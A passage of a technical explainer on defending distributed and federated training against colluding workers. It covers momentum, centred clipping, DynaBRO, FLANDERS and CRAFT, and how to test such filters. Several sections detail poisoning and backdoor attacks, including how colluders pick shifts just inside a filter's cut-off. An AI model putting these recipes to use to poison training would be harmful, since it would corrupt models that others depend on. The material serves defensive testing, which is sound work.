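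The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) colluders, where t is the number of rounds. For 10,000 rounds, that means 41 colluders. The experiments with four colluders among ten workers suggest that smaller groups can also do serious damage.

### Worker momentum and centred clipping

The remedy that Karimireddy and colleagues propose moves the record to the workers. Instead of its latest gradient, each worker sends a running average called its momentum:

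new momentum = (1 − β) × gradient + β × old momentum

With β = 0.9, this averages roughly the last ten gradients, and with β = 0.99 roughly the last 100. The honest workers' noise partly cancels, so their updates lie closer together and colluders must stay closer to them to avoid detection. The server can then use an ordinary single-round filter.

If the gradients are independent, the standard deviation of the momentum is σ√((1 − β)/(1 + β)). The table shows the most that colluders with a tenth of the weight can add over 10,000 rounds if the server discards anything more than three of these smaller standard deviations from the centre.

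| β | Gradients averaged | Honest spread | Total shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | σ | 3,000σ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23σ | 690σ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07σ | 210σ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.02σ | 67σ |

With a very high β, many of the gradients in the average come from outdated versions of the model, so Karimireddy and colleagues combine high momentum with small training steps in their proof. Momentum also does not reduce lasting differences between honest workers, as Ruan and colleagues showed.

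Karimireddy and colleagues show that, with momentum and a suitable robust rule, the average squared length of the gradient falls in proportion to √((1/n + α)/T), where n is the number of workers, α is the fraction that are hostile and T is the number of rounds. The number of rounds needed for a given accuracy is then proportional to 1/n + α, compared with 1/n + α² for SafeguardSGD. With 100 workers, ten of them hostile, the first expression is 11 times as large as it would be without colluders, and the second is twice as large. But the SafeguardSGD proof requires every honest error to stay below a fixed size, while Karimireddy and colleagues assume only that the honest noise has limited variance, which allows colluders to cause more bias.

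They propose centred clipping as the robust rule. The server starts from the previous round's output, v, and measures each worker's difference from it. It shortens any difference longer than a chosen radius, τ, to length τ, then adds the average of the differences to v. This applies Huber's pull to whole vectors, with the previous output as the centre. In the ten-worker example, with v = 1.0 and τ = 0.3, two colluders who send 10 move the output to 1.06, and sending a million would have the same effect.

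A shift in one round's output also moves the centre for the next round, but the effect doesn't grow without limit. If the honest workers all send the same value and the colluders push at full strength every round, the output settles ατ/(1 − α) away from that value. For α = 0.1 this is 0.11τ, slightly more than the 0.1τ possible in one round.

Karimireddy and colleagues tested several rules on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. Five workers colluded in most tests, and 11 in a test of inner-product manipulation, an attack that pushes against the true gradient. Momentum generally helped every rule. Centred clipping did best in almost all cases. Against the two attacks whose updates stay within the noise, its accuracy was close to that of training without attackers.

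Centred clipping also did well when the data were unbalanced. On a version of MNIST where each digit was half as common as the one before, the median, the geometric median and Krum learned only the two most common digits, even though no worker was hostile. Centred clipping didn't have this problem.

### When the colluders change

All these methods assume that the same workers are hostile throughout. Karimireddy and colleagues point out that if a different set can collude in every round, their lower bound applies to all algorithms, because knowing a worker's identity then doesn't help predict its next update.

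A record of past rounds can even make things worse if the adversary changes which workers it controls. Suppose it controls two of ten workers at a time and switches to a new pair every 20 rounds, and the workers use momentum with β = 0.99. After 100 rounds, the adversary has controlled each worker once, and its gradients make up between 8% and 18% of every worker's momentum. The server no longer has any clean updates to compare, although eight workers were honest in every round. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* (Dorfman, Yehya and Levy, 2024) shows that such an attack can defeat momentum even if the colluders change in only about √T of T rounds.

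Permanent removal is also risky in this setting. An adversary who can take over workers briefly could get each one removed in turn, until few honest workers are left.

SafeguardSGD can readmit all workers at the end of each long window. Allen-Zhu and colleagues found that it still performed well against "A Little Is Enough" when they readmitted everyone every three or six passes over the data. But each reset gives colluders a new allowance. With α = 0.1 and a limit of four standard deviations, the total shift over 10,000 rounds rises from 40σ without resets to 126σ with windows of 1,000 rounds and 400σ with windows of 100. The method also has no guarantee if the set of colluders changes in the middle of a window.

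Dorfman and colleagues avoid long records altogether. In their method, DynaBRO, workers sometimes compute many gradients within a single round:

1. The server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, and so on.
2. Each worker computes 2ᴶ gradients.
3. The server applies a robust rule three times: to the workers' first gradients, to their averages over the first half of the gradients, and to their averages over all of them. Call the results g₀, g_half and g_all.
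4. It takes a step using g₀ + 2ᴶ × (g_all − g_half).

The factor 2ᴶ exactly offsets the probability of drawing J, so in the average over all possible draws, the differences cancel in a chain and leave the result for the largest allowed batch, which is about T gradients. Colluders can hide very little bias in a batch that large. Yet each worker computes only about log₂T gradients per round on average, or 13 for a run of 10,000 rounds. Over that run, each worker computes about 130,000 gradients, compared with about 100 million if the server used the largest batch every round.

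Because each step uses only gradients from the current round, colluders gain nothing by changing between rounds. They can still change during a round, and the factor 2ᴶ would then multiply the damage. DynaBRO therefore checks whether g_all and g_half are as close as honest noise would make them, and uses g₀ alone if they aren't. With this check, the method tolerates on the order of √T rounds with mid-round changes, or about 100 in 10,000, ignoring constants. Beyond that, the error grows in proportion to the number of such rounds.

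This doesn't contradict the impossibility result, because a round can now contain thousands of gradients and the colluders have to stay the same throughout the round. An adversary who changes workers after every ten gradients would often break that condition. One round in eight has at least 16 gradients, so in a run of 10,000 rounds, the colluders would change partway through at least 1,250 of them.

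In a test on MNIST, Dorfman and colleagues made eight of 17 workers hostile, choosing a new set at random every K rounds. DynaBRO's accuracy was stable for every K from 5 upwards. Momentum with β = 0.99 failed at K = 100, while β = 0.9 still worked at K = 20. Momentum therefore starts to fail when the hostile workers change about as often as old gradients fade from its average.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each of 25 workers could turn hostile at random for a fixed number of rounds. Momentum with β = 0.9 did slightly better than DynaBRO when about 9% of workers were hostile on average, but DynaBRO did much better when about a third were, even though colluders were sometimes in the majority. All methods used the same total number of gradients. The experiments left out the check on g_all and g_half, so they don't show how well that check works in practice.

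### Forecasting each worker's next update

A server can also use the record to predict what each worker will send. Gabrielli, Belli and colleagues, in *Securing Federated Learning against Extreme Model Poisoning Attacks*, argue that honest training is more predictable than an attack. Their filter, FLANDERS, arranges the models from one round in a matrix, with one column per worker, and forecasts the next matrix as

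A × (previous matrix) × B

Here A describes how parameters influence each other, and B describes how workers do. The server fits both to recent rounds. A worker's residual is the distance between its model and the forecast, and the server keeps the k workers with the smallest residuals. If a worker has no recent record, the server uses the distance between that worker's model and the current global model instead. To keep the calculation manageable, FLANDERS uses only 500 randomly chosen parameters.

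In the tests, 100 workers had uneven data, and the hostile ones changed at random every round. With 80 hostile workers, FLANDERS identified every attacker in all four attacks on all four datasets. With plain averaging, it raised accuracy on MNIST from 11–21% to 75–84%. An older method, FLDetector, did no better than chance, partly because it averages each worker's suspicion scores over past rounds, which relies on the attackers staying the same.

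With 20 hostile workers, FLANDERS was again perfect against three attacks. The fourth attack searches for the largest change that the aggregation rule will accept. Against this attack on MNIST, only 13% of the workers that FLANDERS flagged were hostile, compared with the 20% that random choice would have given.

In every result that Gabrielli and colleagues report, the share of discarded workers who are hostile equals the share of hostile workers who are discarded. Unless both shares are zero, this happens only if the filter discards exactly as many workers as are hostile. So k seems to have been set with the number of hostile workers in mind, although Gabrielli and colleagues say the filter doesn't require knowing it.

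A forecast based on the previous round is also weak against a steady push. If the server doesn't flag a colluder at the start, the colluder's drift becomes part of the record and its later updates look normal. Gabrielli and colleagues recognise this problem for attackers present in the first round, and recommend a robust rule until forecasts are available. When FLANDERS flags a worker, it replaces that worker's entry in the record with an earlier model or the global one, so the attack doesn't distort later forecasts.

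They also tested attackers who knew about the filter. These attackers fitted the same forecasting model to their own workers' data and sent the forecast values, which gave them smaller residuals than the honest workers. The table shows accuracy with 20 workers, five of them hostile, when the attackers knew which parameters the server was checking.

| Dataset | Plain averaging | FLANDERS, then averaging |
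|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 78% | 65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 68% | 61% |
| CIFAR-10 | 25% | 10% |

The filter was therefore worse than no filter, because it discarded honest workers and kept the attackers. When the attackers had to guess which parameters the server was checking, and guessed the network's last layer, accuracy with FLANDERS was within two points of plain averaging on every dataset. Gabrielli and colleagues consider the first case, in which the attackers knew the parameters, unrealistic. A server could make that attack harder by choosing a new secret sample of parameters after the updates arrive, since attackers would then have to match the forecast across the whole model.

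## Testing a filter against colluders

The FLANDERS filter caught every attacker in most of its tests, but it performed worse than using no filter when attackers copied its forecasts. A good test result is therefore weak evidence that a filter works unless the attack was close to the worst the filter allows. Figures in this section without a named source are original calculations.

### Measuring the bias directly

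The designer of a test chooses which workers collude, and so knows the honest average and can measure the bias exactly, in units of σ, and compare it with the predicted worst case. The test needs only saved updates, so it takes far less computation than repeated training runs.

1. Save the honest workers' updates from early, middle and late rounds of an ordinary training run, because the spread changes as the model learns.
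2. Add colluders who all send the same update, at a chosen distance and direction from the honest average.
3. Run the filter. Record the bias, the share of honest weight discarded and the colluders' share of the remaining weight.
4. Repeat with the colluders at many distances, from zero to well past the cut-off, and keep the largest bias.
5. Repeat the whole search with colluders holding 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% of the weight.
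6. Run the filter on honest updates alone and record how many it discards.

The search in the fourth step assumes that the colluders know the filtering rule. With a cut-off of 3 and many honest workers sending normally distributed numbers, it should find a bias of about 0.36σ when colluders hold a tenth of the weight and 0.89σ when they hold a fifth. A much smaller result probably means the search missed the edge of the accepted range.

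A test should use the same honest workers with and without the attack. In *Byzantine-Robust Muon*, Malinovsky, Demidovich and Richtárik (2026) first compared clean runs with 25 honest workers to attacked runs with 20, which also changed how much data each honest worker had. In later experiments, they kept the same 20 honest workers and added five updates, which were copies of the honest average in the clean runs.

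Such copies would distort a test of a filter that uses the MAD. If a fifth of the updates equal the honest average, the MAD shrinks by more than a quarter, and a cut-off of 3 discards 3% of honest updates instead of 0.3%. Updates from five more honest workers would be a better control.

### From bias to accuracy

The size of the bias isn't enough to predict how much it harms the model, because the same bias does far more damage on some tasks than on others. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) measured this in *A Little Is Enough* by shifting every worker's value for every parameter by the same number of standard deviations. The table gives the best accuracy reached during training.

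| Shift in every parameter | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.1% | 59.6% |
| 0.5σ | 89.0% | 28.4% |
| 1σ | 82.4% | 20.9% |
| 1.5σ | 77.8% | 17.5% |

A shift of 0.5σ halves the accuracy on CIFAR-10 but lowers it by only 7 points on MNIST. A per-coordinate filter with a cut-off of 3 allows a shift of 0.89σ when a fifth of the workers collude, so it could pass a test on MNIST and still let colluders ruin a model for a harder task.

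Average accuracy can hide damage to a single class. In one of Malinovsky and colleagues' tests, an attack lowered average accuracy from 88.0% to 74.0%, but accuracy on the worst of the ten classes fell from 72.4% to 25.1%. A backdoor may not lower accuracy at all, so the tester has to measure separately how often the trigger works.

On synthetic data, the tester can compare the trained parameters with the true ones. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) did this in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Sparse Softmax Regression* for a model that sorts examples into several classes. With the median or the trimmed mean, the error fell quickly and then levelled off, and the remaining error was larger when more workers colluded or each worker had less data. Comparing tests with different numbers of workers can mislead. According to the paper's bound, splitting a fixed amount of data among four times as many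 workers doubles the spread of their gradients, and so doubles the part of the error that colluders cause.

### "A Little Is Enough"

Baruch and colleagues designed their attack for rules that keep values near the median. The colluders look for the farthest value that could itself become the median. This requires enough honest workers with values even farther out to form a majority together with the colluders.

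With n workers, m of them colluding, the number of honest workers needed is

s = (n/2 + 1, rounded down) − m

The colluders then choose the largest z for which Φ(z), the fraction of a standard normal distribution below z, is less than (n − s)/n. For each parameter, they all send the honest average plus zσ. In the published example, 24 of 50 workers collude, so s is 26 − 24 = 2. This makes (n − s)/n equal to 48/50, or 0.96, and z is 1.75.

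Baruch and colleagues write that enough honest workers will fall beyond this value with high probability. But their formula divides by all 50 workers, although the two it still needs must come from the 26 honest ones. On average, only one of the 26 falls beyond 1.75σ, and the chance that at least two do is 28%. Counting only honest workers would lower z to 1.43. In large samples, the corrected formula gives exactly the shifted median from the earlier bias calculation, which is 0.32σ when a fifth of the workers collude.

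The attack is therefore a weak test of a cut-off of 3. With 10 colluders among 50 workers, s is 16 and the published formula gives z = 0.47, which moves a plain average by 0.09σ. With the filter, the bias rises to 0.13σ, because the colluders' identical values near the centre shrink the MAD and the filter then discards more honest updates at the low end than at the high end. This is still far below the 0.89σ that colluders could cause at the edge of the cut-off.

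The smaller example with ten workers shows the same gap. If the two colluders send the value from the formula, about 1.03, the filter keeps all ten updates and the bias is 0.006, compared with 0.094 when they send 1.469.

#### The original experiments

Baruch and colleagues assumed that the colluders see only their own workers' data and use it to estimate the average and spread of the honest updates. With 12 colluding workers, the estimated average is typically off by 0.29σ.

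"A Little Is Enough" used larger shifts in its experiments than its formula gives. On MNIST, 12 of 51 workers shifted every parameter by 1.5σ, compared with the formula's 0.60σ for that share of colluders. The attack lowered accuracy under every aggregation rule. Plain averaging did best because averaging over all the workers reduced the shift to 0.36σ.

On CIFAR-10, a fifth of the workers colluded to shift each parameter by one standard deviation. Accuracy fell by 28% with plain averaging, 45% with a trimmed mean, 52% with Bulyan (which selects updates with Krum and then trims each parameter) and 66% with Krum. These must be relative falls, since accuracy was only 59.6% to begin with. With Krum, accuracy fell by a third even when 5% of the workers colluded.

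The backdoor experiments needed much smaller changes. Twelve of 51 workers kept every parameter within 0.2σ of the honest average while training the model to misclassify images with a bright square in one corner.

| Rule | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Backdoor success |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

The backdoor succeeded against the trimmed mean because 12 colluders can set the median by all sending the same value. With this share of colluders, any shared value within about 0.4σ of the honest average becomes the median. The trimmed mean in this test kept only the 27 values nearest the median, so the colluders' share rose from 24% of all values to 44% of those kept.

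A residual filter with a cut-off of 3 would keep nearly all the updates here, so it would behave much like plain averaging and would still be vulnerable to backdoors. When the colluders were allowed to deviate by up to 1σ and put more emphasis on the backdoor, plain averaging on MNIST learned the backdoor perfectly and still classified 95.6% of ordinary images correctly. A cut-off of 3 lets colluders deviate more than four times that far.

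### Inner-product manipulation

This attack tries to make the aggregate point away from the direction that reduces the loss. In the version that Li and colleagues tested, each colluder sends −ε times the honest average. The plain average of all updates is then

(1 − α(1 + ε)) × honest average

Suppose a fraction α of the workers collude, and each sends the mean of the honest updates multiplied by −ε. The average of all the updates reverses direction only if ε exceeds 1/α − 1, which is 4 when a fifth of the workers collude. Below that threshold, the model still moves in the right direction, but more slowly. Li and colleagues tested ε = 0.5 and ε = 100 to cover both cases.

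Whether a filter removes these updates depends on how large the honest average is compared with the spread. Suppose a fifth of the workers collude and the honest average of some parameter is 0.1σ. At ε = 0.5, the colluders are 0.15σ from the honest average and cause little harm. At ε = 100, they are 10.1σ away, and a cut-off of 3 removes them. The most harmful ε that still passes the filter is about 44, which changes the output from 0.1σ to −0.79σ.

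A test at only ε = 0.5 and ε = 100 would therefore miss this filter's weakness. The filter lets colluders reverse any parameter whose honest average is smaller than 0.89σ. If the honest average is 2σ, the filter limits them to ε = 1.2, and the output keeps 55% of its correct value. Colluders who know the rule can choose a different ε for each parameter, which the standard attack doesn't do.

### Min-max and min-sum

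Shejwalkar and Houmansadr introduced these two attacks in 2021. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* describes them as ways of evading defences based on distance. The colluders choose a direction and move away from the honest average until they reach a limit:

- In min-max, they stay no farther from any honest update than the two most distant honest updates are from each other.
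- In min-sum, their total squared distance to the honest updates stays within the largest such total for any honest update.

When 40 honest workers each send a single number, min-max has the colluders send the largest honest value, typically 2.2σ from the average. Min-sum lets them send a value about 2.4σ from the average. The next table compares the attacks when 10 of 50 workers collude and the filter has a cut-off of 3. Its biases are large-sample estimates.

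| Attack | Distance from honest average | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| "A Little Is Enough" | 0.47σ | 0.13σ |
| Inner-product, ε = 10, honest average 0.1σ | 1.1σ | 0.22σ |
| Min-max | 2.2σ | 0.43σ |
| Min-sum | 2.4σ | 0.49σ |
| Just inside the cut-off | 4.47σ | 0.89σ |

None of the standard attacks causes much more than half of the bias that colluders could cause against this filter, but the same attacks can be much harder tests of other filters. In the earlier example with 10,000 independent coordinates, min-max and min-sum both put the colluders about 100σ from the honest mean, close to their best position against a filter that measures the whole update's distance from that mean.

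Colluders who spread this shift evenly use less than a quarter of the distance that a per-coordinate filter allows, and a spectral filter removes them if there are enough workers. A designer should therefore choose test attacks to suit how the filter measures distance.

### The Muon experiments

Malinovsky and colleagues studied Muon, a training method that reshapes each layer's update so that it acts about equally strongly in all directions. The server averaged random pairs of workers' updates and then took the geometric median of those averages. In the image tests, five of 25 workers colluded and the honest workers held very different mixtures of classes.

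The first set of attacks was mild. The tested version of "A Little Is Enough" shifted updates by 0.1σ, although the published formula gives 0.47σ for five colluders among 25. The inner-product attack used ε = 0.1, which left the plain average pointing in the right direction with 78% of its length. Muon's update depends little on the length of the aggregate, so an attack that only shortens it can do little harm. Plain averaging of the pairs matched or beat the geometric median in all twelve comparisons, which covered clean training and three mild attacks.

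A directional attack pushed every parameter against the sign of the honest workers' average. At the mild setting of 0.45σ per parameter, ResNet-18 reached 74.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with Muon and 41.3% with the next best training method. At ten times that strength, the colluders were 4.47σ from the honest average, which happens to be where a per-coordinate filter with a cut-off of 3 would stop accepting them. In these stronger tests, which held the honest workers fixed, accuracy with Muon fell from about 89% without an attack to 34.8% with the geometric median and 19.4% with plain averaging.

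In the most informative test, the colluders could try out the server's rule before sending anything. Each round, they prepared four hostile updates, ran each through the geometric-median aggregator, and sent the one that made the aggregator's output agree least with the honest average.

| Aggregator | No attack | Attack chosen by querying the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of pairs | 88.7% | 10.0% |
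| Geometric median of pairs | 88.1% | 36.5% |

The geometric median lost about 52 points, compared with about 14 under the mild directional attack. It now clearly beat plain averaging, but neither produced a useful model. Malinovsky and colleagues acknowledge that testing four candidates is not an exhaustive search, so a better-informed adversary might do more damage.

A test at only one momentum setting can be misleading. Under the mild directional attack, Muon's accuracy was 73.4% without worker momentum, 82.7% with β = 0.7, 74.0% with β = 0.9 and 51.0% with β = 0.97. Raising the number of colluders from five to eight can also remove the honest majority, because eight colluders can spoil eight of the 13 groups that the pairing produces.

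The language test used a model with 38 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories. Two of nine workers colluded, and the server took the geometric median of the individual updates. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text (1 is perfect), rose from 1.875 to 1.938 with Muon when the colluders pushed each parameter by 7.9σ, and from 5.04 to 7.03 with ordinary gradient descent. The small increase with Muon is encouraging, but the colluders did not adapt to the aggregator. Malinovsky and colleagues describe all their experiments as checks on simulated workers, not evidence of security in deployment.

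### Compression as a test signal

*Compression Footprints* proposes a filter, CRAFT, that computes residuals from how compression changes each update. The server compresses and restores the update, then records five quantities, including the error and the change in the number of near-zero entries. It measures how far each worker's five numbers lie from a point in the region where most workers cluster, and uses that distance to set the worker's weight in a weighted median.

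In the main tests, nine of 25 workers colluded and all workers drew similar data. The table gives final accuracy for a small network on CIFAR-10. DnC is a spectral filter that, unlike CRAFT, needs an estimate of the number of colluders.

| Rule | "A Little Is Enough" | Inner-product | Min-max | Min-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 52.3% | 10.0% | 19.4% | 23.5% |
| Median | 34.8% | 14.0% | 10.9% | 10.0% |
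| Trimmed mean | 40.5% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 10.0% |
| Krum | 23.7% | 48.0% | 17.7% | 10.0% |
| DnC | 57.3% | 51.3% | 58.8% | 59.9% |
| CRAFT | 58.8% | 54.1% | 57.8% | 58.4% |

The "A Little Is Enough" attack, with z = 1, shifted the plain average by 0.36σ, and averaging again beat the median. With this many colluders, a filter with a cut-off of 3 could allow a shift of about 2.8σ. The inner-product attack used ε = 10, which reversed the direction of the plain average and nearly tripled its length, so the 10% accuracy is unsurprising. Across three datasets and six attacks, CRAFT was best in seven of 18 cases and within 1.7 points of the best in the others.

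In the experiments, the colluders' share of the final weight under the min-max attack rose from 0.28% to 1.21% as the honest workers' data became more uneven, still far below their original 36%. A complete log would also include the weight that honest workers lost. CRAFT gives each worker a weight of 1/(1 + (2r)⁴), where r is the worker's distance from the central point divided by the radius that contains a majority of workers. At r = 1 the weight is 6%, so nearly half of the honest workers get less than that even without an attack. Clean accuracy still stayed close to that of plain averaging when the workers' data were similar.

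In one test, the attacker had access to the complete filter, tried different strengths of the inner-product attack, and sent whichever moved CRAFT's output farthest. On CIFAR-10, this did little more damage than the standard attack. On Fashion-MNIST, it increased the loss of accuracy, and the colluders' weight occasionally jumped. The test covers only part of what an informed attacker could do, because it varied only the attack's strength. Colluders could also change the attack's direction or design an update that gives ordinary compression measurements.

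### When the attack is crude

Wang and colleagues also tested their method on records of the board game Connect Four. With ten workers, two of them hostile, accuracy was 26.8% with plain averaging and 75.1% with either the median or the trimmed mean. Training on all the data in one place gave 74.5%.

In the simulations, hostile workers sent random noise, reversed their gradients and multiplied them by five, or multiplied ten coordinates by −10. These attacks can quickly expose an implementation error, because almost any robust rule should stop such large outliers. But the colluders didn't try to stay within the accepted range, so the high accuracy doesn't show how much bias they could have caused by doing so. Fu and colleagues' backdoor tests have the same limitation.

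None of these recent comparisons includes the basic filter, which applies a cut-off to distances from the median, measured in MADs. A designer who uses that filter has to run the bias search on it directly.

### How many colluders are realistic?

In most of these tests, colluders made up between 20% and 36% of the workers. Shejwalkar and colleagues argued in 2022 that the share in deployed systems is much smaller, because an attacker would have to control an implausible number of real devices to reach the shares tested. If they are right, a filter that fails at 20% may still be adequate in practice, and the accuracy it loses in rounds without an attack deserves more attention.

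The argument is strongest for large fleets of phones. An attacker might control 1,000 of a million phones, or 0.1%. If every phone took part, a filter with a cut-off of 3 would allow a bias of only about 0.003σ. With random cohorts of 20, 98% of rounds would contain no colluder. Most of the other rounds would contain a single colluder with 5% of the weight, enough to cause a bias of about 0.16σ.

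In an open training run, an attacker can register new workers instead of taking over existing devices. Covenant-72B included 16.9 updates in an average round, so one person running four accepted accounts would have held almost a quarter of the weight. Even if colluders have held a low share in the past, someone can add accounts later.

A designer should therefore report results for small and large shares of colluders, and base the main requirement on how hard it is for workers to join. For a phone system with strong checks on device identity, results at 1% and 5% matter most. For an open run with a few dozen workers and easy registration, a filter that has passed tests only at 5% is not ready for use.

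### Symptoms and likely causes

| Symptom | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Plain averaging beats the filter under attack | The attack is too mild, or the filter discards too many honest updates |
| Measured bias is far below the predicted worst case | The colluders are not at the edge of the accepted range |
| Measured bias is above the prediction | The MAD is noisy, honest updates are not normal, or the cohort contains more colluders than expected |
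| Accuracy falls without an attack | The cut-off is too tight, or the filter removes an honest group with unusual data |
| The scale is exactly zero | More than half of the updates have the same value, often because of compression |
| Each coordinate looks normal but the model fails | The colluders make small shifts in many coordinates at once |
| Average accuracy is good but one class fails | The filter discards workers with rare data, or the attack targets that class |
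| Every round passes but the model slowly gets worse | The colluders push in the same direction each round |
| Accuracy collapses after a few more workers collude | Bucketing or a small cohort has given the colluders a majority |
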